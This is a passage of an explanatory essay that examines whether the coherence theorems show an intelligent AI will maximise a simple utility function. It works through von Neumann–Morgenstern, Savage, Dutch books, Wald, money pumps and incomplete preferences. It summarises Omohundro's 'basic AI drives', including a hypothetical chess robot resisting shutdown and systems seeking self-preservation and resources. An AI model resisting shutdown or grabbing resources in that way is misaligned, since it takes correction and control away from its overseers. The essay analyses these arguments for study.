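# Does greater intelligence imply coherent maximisation of a simple utility function?

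## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s. Since 2007, writers on AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have used the theory to argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine, whatever its design, will act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. They argue that a machine that acted otherwise would waste its resources or could be exploited by anyone who noticed. Many people take the argument to show also that such a machine will pursue one simple goal to the exclusion of everything else, but that conclusion needs further premises.

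### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

Suppose Mara's evening can end with a meal at a Thai restaurant, a pizza, or toast at home. These are the *outcomes*, the things she has preferences between. She prefers the Thai meal to the pizza and the pizza to the toast. The pizzeria is open every evening, but the Thai restaurant closes without warning on about three evenings in ten. If Mara walks there and finds it shut, the pizzeria will have stopped serving by the time she gets back, and she will have to eat toast. So she has to choose between a certain pizza and a 70% chance of Thai food with a 30% chance of toast. Economists call a set of outcomes, each with its own probability, a *lottery*.

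Mara's ranking is not enough to decide whether she should walk, because it leaves out how much better she finds one meal than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured this by the risks a person will accept. If toast has a value of 0 and the Thai meal 100, and Mara finds a walk with a 60% chance of Thai food exactly as good as the certain pizza, then the pizza has a value of 60. This gives a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The walk's expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, which is higher than the pizza's 60, so Mara walks. If the restaurant were open only half the time, the walk's expected utility would be 50 and she would have the pizza. An *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected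 utility, for some utility function.

The numbers summarise a pattern of choices and don't measure pleasure. Their zero and unit are arbitrary. As Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* when stating von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, replacing a utility function *u* with *au* + *b*, for any positive *a*, describes the same preferences. If Mara's choices fit the numbers, the utility function is a *representation* of her preferences, whether or not anything in her head computes it.

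Whether behaviour looks consistent also depends on what counts as an outcome. Here the outcomes are final states, meaning what Mara has eaten by bedtime. If she minds walking in the rain, the outcome has to include the walk. In the extreme case, an outcome is a whole *history*, the complete sequence of what an agent observes and does. The same behaviour can look consistent when the outcomes are histories and inconsistent when they are final states.

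Some preferences fit no utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gives an example in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A diner prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then swaps pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom, both for free. He now has the slice he started with and one penny less. A series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one, but that leaves it worse off overall, is called a *money pump*. The diner has followed a *dominated strategy*, which means that another option open to him, in this case keeping his slice, is never worse and sometimes better.

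### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A sufficiently capable system avoids choices that waste what it values or that others can exploit.
2. A system that avoids all such choices acts as an expected-utility maximiser.
3. An expected-utility maximiser has a goal, which it pursues across many circumstances.
4. That goal is simple and far-reaching: one can state it briefly, and pursuing it means changing a great deal of the world.

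Only the step from avoiding waste to maximising expected utility is mathematical. People usually support it by citing "coherence theorems", though the name is disputed. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley takes the phrase to mean theorems on which any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and he denies that anyone has proved one. The first step is a prediction about machines, which no theorem about preferences could establish. *AI prediction case study 5*, which examines the argument in its original form, points out that the fact that a system would be exploitable unless it maximised expected utility does not directly imply that anything will drive it to become a maximiser. The claim that a maximiser has a goal depends on what "goal" means, and the claim about simplicity depends on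 which utility functions real systems turn out to have.

### Who asserted what

The argument began with Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on software that could improve itself. His *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) defines a "vulnerability" as anything that uses up a system's resources without any benefit by the system's own standards. His example was a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles. Economists had started from axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept. Omohundro saw that a machine with a complicated history might not accept them, and he thought it was a stronger argument to show that breaking them wastes resources.

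Omohundro argued that a capable system would remove all its vulnerabilities, not just the ones that happen to hurt it. Evolution removes irrational behaviour only in situations that actually arise. He gave the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Its ancestors had never met a shiny bumper, so evolution had not removed this behaviour. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself could consider situations it had not yet met and repair its weaknesses in advance. He concluded that a system with no vulnerabilities left must behave as a "rational economic agent", meaning an expected-utility maximiser.

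Omohundro asserted both steps, but with qualifications that later retellings tend to drop. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, the incentive to remove irrationalities holds only where removing them does not take too many resources, and full economic rationality is the limit of the process. By 2013 he had added an argument that does not depend on self-improvement. In Self-Aware Systems' *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), he considered the engineers of a missile-defence system, who have to decide which incoming missiles to target. He argued that with lives at stake they will have strong reasons to build a self-consistent system, and hence one that maximises expected utility.

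Omohundro assumes that the system has a goal; he does not derive one. His 2008 lecture defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The paper behind the lecture, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), starts from "goal-seeking systems" and argues that self-improvement will lead them to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. An argument that starts with a system that may have no goals and tries to derive them from the avoidance of waste is different from his.

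He left the content of the utility function open. His examples of what agents might seek include money, world peace, happiness, chess victories and proofs of theorems. He also expected realistic goals to conflict. For example, a machine that has to play both chess and checkers needs some way to weigh one against the other, which the utility function provides. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy, so he predicted that systems with very different goals would share four "drives", towards efficiency, self-preservation, the acquisition of resources and creativity, unless their designers took explicit steps against them. A chess robot would resist being switched off because it couldn't play chess while off. None of this requires the goal to be simple, since an agent working for world peace has as much use for resources as one that plays chess.

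Yudkowsky's essay mainly defends the step from undominated choices to expected utility, and he is careful not to overstate what follows from it. He imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, with $100 million to spend and a long list of ways to save lives. If Robert saves as many lives as the money allows, his choices will fit a single cutoff price per life (setting aside options too large for the budget). If no price fits, he could have saved more people with the same money. Yet Robert need not have any price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, and nothing on the list falls between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

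Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He claims only that an advanced system would look coherent to humans, at least approximately and "barring special cases", if they could not catch it going in circles. He offers his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and leaves the proofs to others.

Yudkowsky does not claim that the resulting goal is simple. He writes that the theorem does not determine which things to value or how much. The diner could adopt any of at least six consistent rankings of toppings and stop losing pennies. Robert could count one child as equal to five grandparents, or give each age group its own weight, and remain coherent. A utility function can include as many separate concerns as the agent has. Yudkowsky has also applied Omohundro's point about resources to a goal as rich as a galaxy full of happy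 beings, in a passage that the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* reproduces. On his view, the argument applies even to an advanced system whose goal is very complex.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a wide public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which relies on two theses from his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with a broad range of final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, as Omohundro had argued. Neither thesis implies that a more intelligent system will have a simpler goal, and the orthogonality thesis fits poorly with that idea because it treats intelligence and goals as free to vary independently.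 On whether a superintelligence would have a final goal at all, John Danaher's commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) reads Bostrom as supposing that programmers could give it stable and overwhelming final goals, and emphasises that this is a supposition about what is possible.

It is hard to find a writer who claims that the utility function would be simple. In defending his definition, Thornley quotes eight statements of the coherence argument by various writers. They mention expected utility, dominated strategies and lost money, and one treats utility maximisers as inevitable, but none mentions a simple goal. The idea most likely comes from stock examples such as chess robots and machines that fill the world with paperclips. These are used because their goals can be stated in a few words, which is no evidence that real systems will have similar goals. Some people do argue that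 programmers would find a simple goal easier to install than anything resembling human values. They may be right, but that argument is about how people build machines and does not depend on whether incoherent choices leave an agent worse off.

### Four properties that the debate runs together

Saying that a utility function describes a system's behaviour tells us very little about the system. Omohundro's driver has no consistent ranking of Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley, so no utility function over places fits him. But he perfectly maximises a utility function over whole histories that assigns 1 to the exact journey he makes and 0 to every other. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all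 others. Critics infer from this that the description is empty.

Having consistent preferences does not amount to having a goal. A system is *goal-directed* if it acts to bring about some result across many circumstances, so that knowing the result helps to predict how it acts. A thermostat set to 20 degrees always switches on the heater when the room is colder and switches it off when the room is warmer. Levine proposes a test in which the thermostat is connected to an air conditioner instead. When the room is cold, the thermostat now switches on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. A warm room therefore helps to predict the thermostat's effect on the temperature only while it is connected to a heater. AI Impacts mentions a simpler example, a creature that is content to always take whichever option is labelled "A".

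A nurse who is bringing up two children, restoring a boat and serving on a school board is goal-directed by any ordinary standard. If the boatyard closes she finds another, if the board votes her down she lobbies its members, and someone who knows her projects can predict much of this. But a *simple goal* is one that a person can specify briefly, relative to a stated language or model of the world, and nobody could briefly specify how she weighs an evening on the boat against staying home with a sick child. She probably has some inconsistent preferences too. Omohundro himself remarked that the economists' rational agent is a poor model of human beings, yet people pursue goals. The four properties therefore don't form a series in which each requires the one before it.

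A chess program's goal, checkmate, is simple, at least to anyone who already knows the rules. The program looks many moves ahead for checkmate against every defence, but it does nothing to protect its power cable. Omohundro's chess robot would defend the cable, because it ranks futures of the world by how many games it wins in them, while the program ranks only positions on a board. A goal can therefore be simple without being far-reaching, and someone who claims that future AI systems will have goals that are both needs a reason for each claim.

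The definition of "greater intelligence" should not assume any of these properties. Omohundro's definition gives every intelligent system a goal, which settles part of the question in advance. A more useful definition is success over a wide range of tasks, however the system achieves it. Researchers can measure that, at least in part, without first deciding what a goal is. One measure that Levine describes is the *time horizon*, the time a skilled human would need for the hardest tasks on which a system still succeeds about half the time. In 2019 the best systems could manage only software tasks that take a person seconds, but by May 2026 their horizon was about sixteen hours. It took around seven months to double for most of that period, and less time towards the end. Because these are all software tasks, the figure covers only part of what "a wide range of tasks" should include.

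## What do the coherence theorems prove?

People who argue that an agent that avoids waste will maximise expected utility usually cite several mathematical results together, some about preferences and others about beliefs. The most famous, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, does not involve waste, losses or exploitation.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent that compares lotteries. Write *L* ⪰ *M* if the agent finds lottery *L* at least as good as lottery *M*. The agent strictly prefers *L*, written *L* ≻ *M*, if *L* ⪰ *M* holds and *M* ⪰ *L* does not. It is indifferent, written *L* ∼ *M*, if both hold. A lottery can have other lotteries as prizes, so *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* gives *L* with probability *p* and *N* the rest of the time. The agent cares only about the probabilities with which it finally gets each outcome. The theorem has four axioms:

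- *Completeness*: for all *L* and *M*, either *L* ⪰ *M* or *M* ⪰ *L*. The agent can compare any two lotteries, however unlike their prizes.
- *Transitivity*: if *L* ⪰ *M* and *M* ⪰ *N*, then *L* ⪰ *N*. The agent's comparisons line up in a single order.
- *Continuity*: if *L* ≻ *M* ≻ *N*, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≻ *M* ≻ *qL* + (1 − *q*)*N*. No prize is so good or so bad that it outweighs every difference in probability. Someone who prefers a dollar to nothing, and nothing to death, must accept some tiny risk of death for a dollar.
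- *Independence*: for all *L*, *M* and *N*, and every *p* above 0 and below 1, *L* ⪰ *M* if and only if *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ⪰ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*. If a coin toss decides whether the agent gets its pick or some third prize, the third prize makes no difference to what it should pick.

Philosophers dispute completeness and independence most, and the next section asks whether an agent that violates them has anything to lose.

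Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, which gives each outcome a number, such that for all lotteries *L* and *M*

*L* ⪰ *M* if and only if Σ *pᵢu*(*oᵢ*) ≥ Σ *qᵢu*(*oᵢ*).

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the probabilities of outcome *oᵢ* under *L* and *M*, so the two sums are the lotteries' expected utilities. Under the theorem, the only other functions that represent the same preferences in this way are positive affine transformations of *u*, which have the form *au* + *b* with *a* positive.

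The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's choices, as we did when we used a 60% chance of Thai food to set the value of Mara's pizza. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If we set *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0, then *u*(B) = 0.7.

These numbers determine the agent's choices even between lotteries it has never faced. Let lottery X give an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of C, and let lottery Y give an even chance of A or C. X has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and Y has 0.5, so the agent must choose X.

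The axioms lead to the same answer without any utilities. By independence, we can replace B in X with the gamble that the agent finds equally good. The 80% chance of B becomes a 56% chance of A and a 24% chance of C. Together with the 20% chance of C already in X, this makes X as good as a 56% chance of A and a 44% chance of C. Y gives only a 50% chance of A. Since both lotteries now involve only A and C, and the agent prefers A to C, it has to prefer X.

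If we replace *u* with 4*u* + 1, the three outcomes get the values 5, 3.8 and 1, and X still beats Y, by 3.24 to 3. If we square the utilities instead, they become 1, 0.49 and 0, which still ranks A above B and B above C. But Y now beats X, by 0.5 to 0.392, so the squared utilities describe a different agent, one more willing to gamble on A.

Completeness and transitivity alone are therefore not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, on a finite set of options, those two axioms give an "ordinal" utility function, in which only the order of the numbers is meaningful. The other two axioms make the distances between the numbers meaningful too. In the example, B lies seven-tenths of the way from C to A on any permitted scale.

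Nothing else about the numbers is meaningful. We can't call one outcome twice as good as another, because moving the zero changes the ratio. We also can't compare two agents by their utilities. The encyclopedia imagines two people who have exactly the same preferences among three holidays and all the lotteries between them. One may love the best holiday while the other thinks it merely the least bad. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, writing that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as whatever one may correctly average by probability.

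### Savage, Dutch books and Wald

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent knows the odds of every lottery, which people deciding on a career or a medical treatment rarely do. The statistician Leonard Savage removed this assumption in 1954. His agent has preferences among acts, whose outcomes depend on which state the world is in. Savage derived the agent's probabilities from those preferences. Suppose a woman would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if her train is late. By his definition, she considers rain more likely than a late train. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function fits all her comparisons of this kind. That function and a utility function, which is unique up to a positive affine transformation, together represent all her preferences among acts.

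Savage's theorem requires some strange acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that, for every outcome, there must be an act that produces it in every state of the world. If total bliss for everyone is an outcome, the agent must have preferences about an act that produces it even in a state where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

A later theorem by Ethan Bolker, which Richard Jeffrey made the basis of his own decision theory, doesn't need such acts. Preferences, probabilities and utilities all apply to propositions, such as "it will rain today". But the agent's preferences no longer determine its probabilities, because two pairs of probability and utility functions can represent the same preferences and differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

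Dutch book arguments concern only beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Tom is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. He considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so Tom loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If he were only 40% confident of each, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from him for 80 cents, and Tom would have to pay out $1, again losing 20 cents.

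In general, a bookmaker can find bets like these if and only if a person's degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A companion argument covers how people revise their beliefs when they get new evidence. Neither argument restricts what anyone wants. Omohundro's driver could have flawless beliefs about the roads around San Francisco and still drive in circles. The arguments also rely on Tom being willing to pay as much for a ticket as he expects it to pay out on average, which is already a small part of expected utility theory.

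The result that comes closest to joining dominated strategies to expected utility is by another statistician, Abraham Wald. He studied rules for acting on evidence when the true state of the world is unknown. Suppose someone has to decide each morning whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it costs her 2 units of annoyance whether or not it rains, getting wet costs 10, and staying dry without it costs nothing. The forecast is right 80% of the time, in wet weather and in dry. She could follow any of four simple rules:

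| Rule | Expected loss if it rains | Expected loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 2 | 2 |
| Never take it | 10 | 0 |
| Take it when the forecast is for rain | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Take it when the forecast is for dry weather | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Following the forecast is better than defying it in both kinds of weather, so defying it is a dominated strategy, and no belief about the weather makes it the best choice. Each of the other three rules is best for some belief about the chance of rain. If she thinks the chance is above 50%, she should always take the umbrella. If she thinks it is below about 6%, she should never take it, and in between she should follow the forecast.

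Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved a general version of this. A rule is a "Bayes solution" if it has the lowest expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the possible states. Under weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes solution, there is a Bayes solution that does at least as well in every state. So a person who wants to avoid dominated rules loses nothing by choosing one that minimises expected loss, given some set of beliefs.

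But Wald assumed a loss function from the start. In the example, the losses of 2, 10 and 0 were fixed before the rules were compared, and so was the decision to average them over the forecast's mistakes. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) includes the loss function, which he calls the "weight function", among the things he must make assumptions about before he can develop his general theory. A loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed. His theorem therefore shows that an agent which already has a utility function, and already averages it over chance errors, should act as though it also had probabilities for the unknown states. An agent with cyclic preferences between being wet, being dry and carrying an umbrella has no loss function, so Wald's theorem does not apply to it.

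### Money pumps

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker are *representation theorems*, which show that if preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them. If an agent violates an axiom, the theorems imply only that no utility function fits its choices. Showing that the agent would lose something requires a separate argument, such as the money pump that cost Yudkowsky's diner a penny.

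In a costlier case, a woman compares cars by whichever feature strikes her most. She prefers car B to car A because it is faster, C to B because it is safer, and A to C because it is more beautiful. She will pay $200 to swap any of these cars for the one she prefers to it. She owns A and has $3,000 in the bank, and a dealer makes her three offers.

1. He offers B in exchange for A and $200. She accepts, and has B and $2,800.
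2. He offers C in exchange for B and $200. She accepts, and has C and $2,600.
3. He offers A in exchange for C and $200. She accepts, and has A and $2,400.

She now has the car she started with and $600 less. Her preferences haven't changed, so the dealer can start again, and after five rounds she has car A and no money.

This works only if her preferences stay fixed during the trades and she is willing to make every trade they favour. Someone must also offer the trades, or her surroundings must have the same effect, as the roads did for Omohundro's driver. The outcomes must consist only of cars and money, because if she enjoys swapping cars, the enjoyment may have been worth $600 to her.

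This simple pump also requires her to be short-sighted. Suppose she knows in advance that the dealer will make these three offers and no more. She can see that if she ever holds C, she will pay to swap it for A. If she accepts the second offer, she will therefore end up with A and $600 less, whereas if she refuses, she will keep B and have paid only $200. She prefers B to A, so she refuses. Knowing that she will do so, she still accepts the first offer, and ends up with a car she prefers to her old one at a price she was happy to pay. The pump fails even though her preferences are still cyclic. Johan Gustafsson and other philosophers have since designed more elaborate pumps to exploit agents who know about every offer in advance.

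A money pump is thus an argument with premises about how an agent trades and what it can foresee, and someone who doubts a premise can reject the conclusion. The representation theorems hold whatever the world is like. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent which satisfies their axioms maximises expected utility. This is easily confused with the claim that an agent which avoids exploitation maximises expected utility, which they did not prove. Getting from avoiding exploitation to the axioms requires a successful money pump against violations of each axiom, and the car dealer's pump works only against cyclic preferences.

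### Some utility function exists, but which one?

If an agent satisfies all four axioms, some utility function fits its choices, but the theorem doesn't narrow down which one.

Suppose an agent has preferences about 1,000 possible outcomes. If we set the utility of the best at 1 and the worst at 0, each of the other 998 utilities can be anything from 0 to 1. Because the theorem holds in both directions, every possible list of these 998 numbers describes an agent that satisfies the axioms. A few of the lists follow a short rule, such as "1 for every outcome with a paperclip in it and 0 for the rest", but the great majority do not, because there are far fewer short rules than lists. An agent whose utilities follow no short rule is exactly as coherent as one whose utilities do. So the theorem gives no support to the idea that a coherent agent's goal will be simple.

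The theorems also don't show that the agent computes expected utilities. A machine could choose between lotteries by looking up each pair in a table. If the entries happen to satisfy the axioms, a utility function represents the machine's preferences, even though the machine stores no utilities and multiplies nothing by a probability. The machine could also follow rules of thumb that happen to agree with one another. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) illustrate the point with a bank machine, which we can represent as a human teller who never tires of work even though it is a machine.

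### Real utilities, or only "as if"?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the functions in these theorems describe anything real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following a 2000 paper by Lyle Zynda, sets out the usual argument for expected utility theory in three premises. The first is that rational preferences obey the axioms. The second is that if a person's preferences obey the axioms, probabilities and utilities can represent them. The third, which the encyclopedia calls the Reality Condition, is that if probabilities and utilities can represent her preferences, she really has those degrees of belief and really prefers acts with higher expected utility. Mathematicians have proved the second premise, but the third is a claim about minds that the theorems don't prove.

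Meacham and Weisberg use a story about Sherlock Holmes to argue that the probabilities and utilities a coherence theorem assigns to an agent need not match the agent's beliefs and desires. Suppose Holmes maximises expected utility, and a blow to the head then gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he still acts in ways that keep her safe. His preferences, in the sense of what he is disposed to choose, have not changed. The theorem therefore assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer match what he believes and wants. This psychology is odd, but no theorem rules it out. Anyone who thinks it impossible is relying on a further assumption about how beliefs and desires produce action.

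The same choices also fit other descriptions. Zynda observed that any agent we can represent as an expected-utility maximiser whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability can also be represented as an agent whose degrees of belief break those laws and who follows a different rule. Meacham and Weisberg give an example that replaces each probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 8, and anything below 50% becomes negative. More likely events still get higher numbers. An agent with these degrees of belief, and a rule that in effect converts them back to probabilities before averaging, would make exactly the same choices as an ordinary maximiser, so we could not tell which of the two it was by watching it choose.

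According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda concluded that only what all these descriptions have in common is real. On that view, it can be a fact that someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it *much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. Nobody has to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes longer, presumably because the two probabilities are so close. If so, the size of the gap between two degrees of belief affects how people behave, and a theory that keeps only their order leaves out something real.

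A realist, who holds that agents really have utilities and degrees of belief, can answer in several ways. One is to define both in terms of preferences, so that having a certain utility function just *means* having the preferences it represents. The Reality Condition is then true by definition but has no psychological content. Meacham and Weisberg add that an agent with utilities of this kind maximises expected utility automatically, so there is no point in advising it to do so. Another answer, which the encyclopedia also traces to Zynda, is that facts independent of the agent's preferences decide which representation is correct. This answer seems more promising to me, but someone then has to find those facts without help from a representation theorem.

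The evidence suggests that people's choices do not fit expected utility theory well. Meacham and Weisberg note that many people will drive across town to buy $50 worth of groceries for $40, but not to buy a $2,295 computer for $2,285, though they would save $10 either way. Experiments have found that people violate both independence and transitivity, and psychologists have other models that predict human choices better than expected utility theory does.

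One could claim only that *if* someone's preferences did satisfy the axioms, the theorem's functions would describe her mind. Meacham and Weisberg reply that there is no evidence for such a precise claim about a kind of agent nobody has met, since a mind could produce orderly preferences in many ways. Their reply applies equally to a future machine, though researchers may be able to look inside the machine and check. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) raises the same objection about probabilities, that the theorems don't show that the function built from an agent's preferences matches its degrees of belief. He would rather start with degrees of belief that are justified separately, for example by their closeness to the truth, and derive advice about preferences from them.

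Omohundro and Yudkowsky can reply that they don't need the Reality Condition. They argue that an advanced machine will act *as if* it maximised expected utility, and if a machine reliably outmanoeuvres people, it matters little to those people whether it contains a utility function or a very large table. I think this reply is right, but it makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. Meacham and Weisberg observe that, by the theorem, acting as if one maximised expected utility is the same as having preferences that satisfy the axioms. So once someone has argued that a machine will satisfy the axioms, saying that it will act like a maximiser adds nothing about its behaviour.

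The description is still useful for prediction once somebody has measured some of the agent's preferences. In the example with A, B and C, one observed point of indifference was enough to predict the choice between X and Y. If we had known only that the agent satisfied the axioms, we could not have predicted even whether it would choose A over C.

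## Must an agent that avoids exploitation maximise expected utility?

The car dealer's pump works against cyclic preferences. An agent without cycles can still violate completeness or independence, and then no utility function represents its preferences. To argue that avoiding waste leads to maximising expected utility, one therefore has to show that these violations also lead to waste. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley complains that people have skipped this step. He went through the results they cite and found that none supplies it. Even Wald's theorem, which does concern dominated strategies, assumes complete and transitive preferences. Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley reads him as showing only that such an agent has no cycles, and then assuming that it ranks every option against every other.

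Some readers replied that nobody had meant "coherence theorem" so strictly. One critic offered a short theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip ever costs it money. If it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand payment to go from world 3 back to world 1, because otherwise it would lose money on the round trip. This connects exploitation with a kind of coherence, but it rules out only cycles. It also assumes complete preferences by giving the agent a price for every move, as the critic acknowledged. The critic argued, fairly, that a plain English summary always leaves out some of a theorem's assumptions, and the two of them agreed about the mathematics. Leaving out completeness matters, though, because an agent can apparently have incomplete preferences without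 losing anything.

### Options that an agent does not rank

Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, as most people are between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either one would make her prefer it. But she may still not prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. In that case she has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, and her preferences are *incomplete*.

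No utility function can represent a gap like this. She has no preference between the egg and the album, so a utility function would have to assign them the same number. She also has no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar, so those would need the same number too. The egg would then have the same number with or without the dollar, yet she prefers to have the dollar.

Although she has to choose something, a single choice doesn't show whether she prefers that option or picked it arbitrarily. To find a gap in her preferences, an observer has to improve one option slightly and see whether she still sometimes picks the other. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025, *Small amendment arguments*) derive the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the tests need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

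### From A to B to A-minus

Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a dollar less in her purse, and B the album. She prefers A to A-minus but does not rank B against either. She owns the egg and knows a dealer will make her two offers.

1. He offers the album in exchange for the egg. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept.
2. He offers the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar. She doesn't prefer the album to A-minus, so she may accept again.

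If she accepts both offers, she ends up with A-minus, when she could have had A by doing nothing. That is a dominated strategy, and she had all the information she needed to avoid it. But her preferences allow her to make these trades but don't require it, whereas the car buyer preferred each new car to the one she had.

Thornley proposes a rule that such agents should never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. After the woman gives up A for B, she will refuse A-minus because it is worse than A. She can follow the rule without acting against her preferences, since she never preferred A-minus to B.

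Thornley argues that the rule will never require this, however long the series of offers. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would make it act against its preferences if it preferred Y to Z but had to refuse Y for being worse than X. But if Y is worse than X and Z is worse than Y, then by transitivity Z is also worse than X. An agent that foresaw being left with only worse options would not have turned X down.

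### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalised this idea in a set of theorems. He calls an agent "invulnerable" if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and its way of choosing never permits one. The woman with the egg does not meet the second condition until she adopts a rule.

Petersen's condition on preferences is weaker than transitivity. It rules out only cycles in which the agent finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. He combines this with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers whole plans and rejects any that its present preferences rule out, as well as any that was worse, at an earlier point, than another plan then available. It may choose any remaining plan.

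How much the rule guarantees depends on how the agent looks ahead. If outcomes are certain, even an agent that considers only the current offer can't be forced into a loss. An agent that plans ahead and follows the rule never ends up with a dominated outcome. This also holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that works backwards from its own predicted later choices doesn't need that condition. All these guarantees assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed and that it knows which offers might come. An agent that receives an offer it had never imagined may regret an earlier choice, but so may an expected-utility maximiser.

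Under this rule, once the woman has swapped her egg for the album, she will reliably refuse A-minus, just as if she preferred the album to it. With enough choices like this, her preferences might become complete in practice, an effect known as "trammelling". Petersen thinks this does not happen when the agent foresees its choices. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. Unforeseen options can in effect fill some of the gaps in an agent's preferences, but not all of them. If the options fall into separate groups, and the agent can compare options only within a group, it will always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups.

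John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, objected in a comment on Petersen's post that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. He is right about any single run of choices. If an agent prefers no available option to the one it picks, some complete ranking puts that option at the top, so a single run is always consistent with maximising some utility function. But over many runs in which the woman chooses between the album and the egg, sometimes with the extra dollar and sometimes without, she will take each option on some occasions, and no single utility function allows that.

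### Gustafsson's money pump for completeness

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, agrees that the pump with two offers doesn't force anyone to lose. It is also a poor way to make money, since the dealer may end up having merely swapped an album for an egg. Gustafsson therefore designed a pump that does force a loss. In terms of the egg and the album, the woman knows that she will get up to four offers, in this order, and that accepting one ends the series:

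1. keep the egg and pay $1;
2. keep the egg and pay $2;
3. swap the egg for the album;
4. swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses them all, she keeps the egg and pays nothing. Suppose her gap is wide enough that a couple of dollars don't close it. Gustafsson also argues for a principle of precaution, which says that she should not pass up an option if doing so might leave her with something worse and could not get her anything better.

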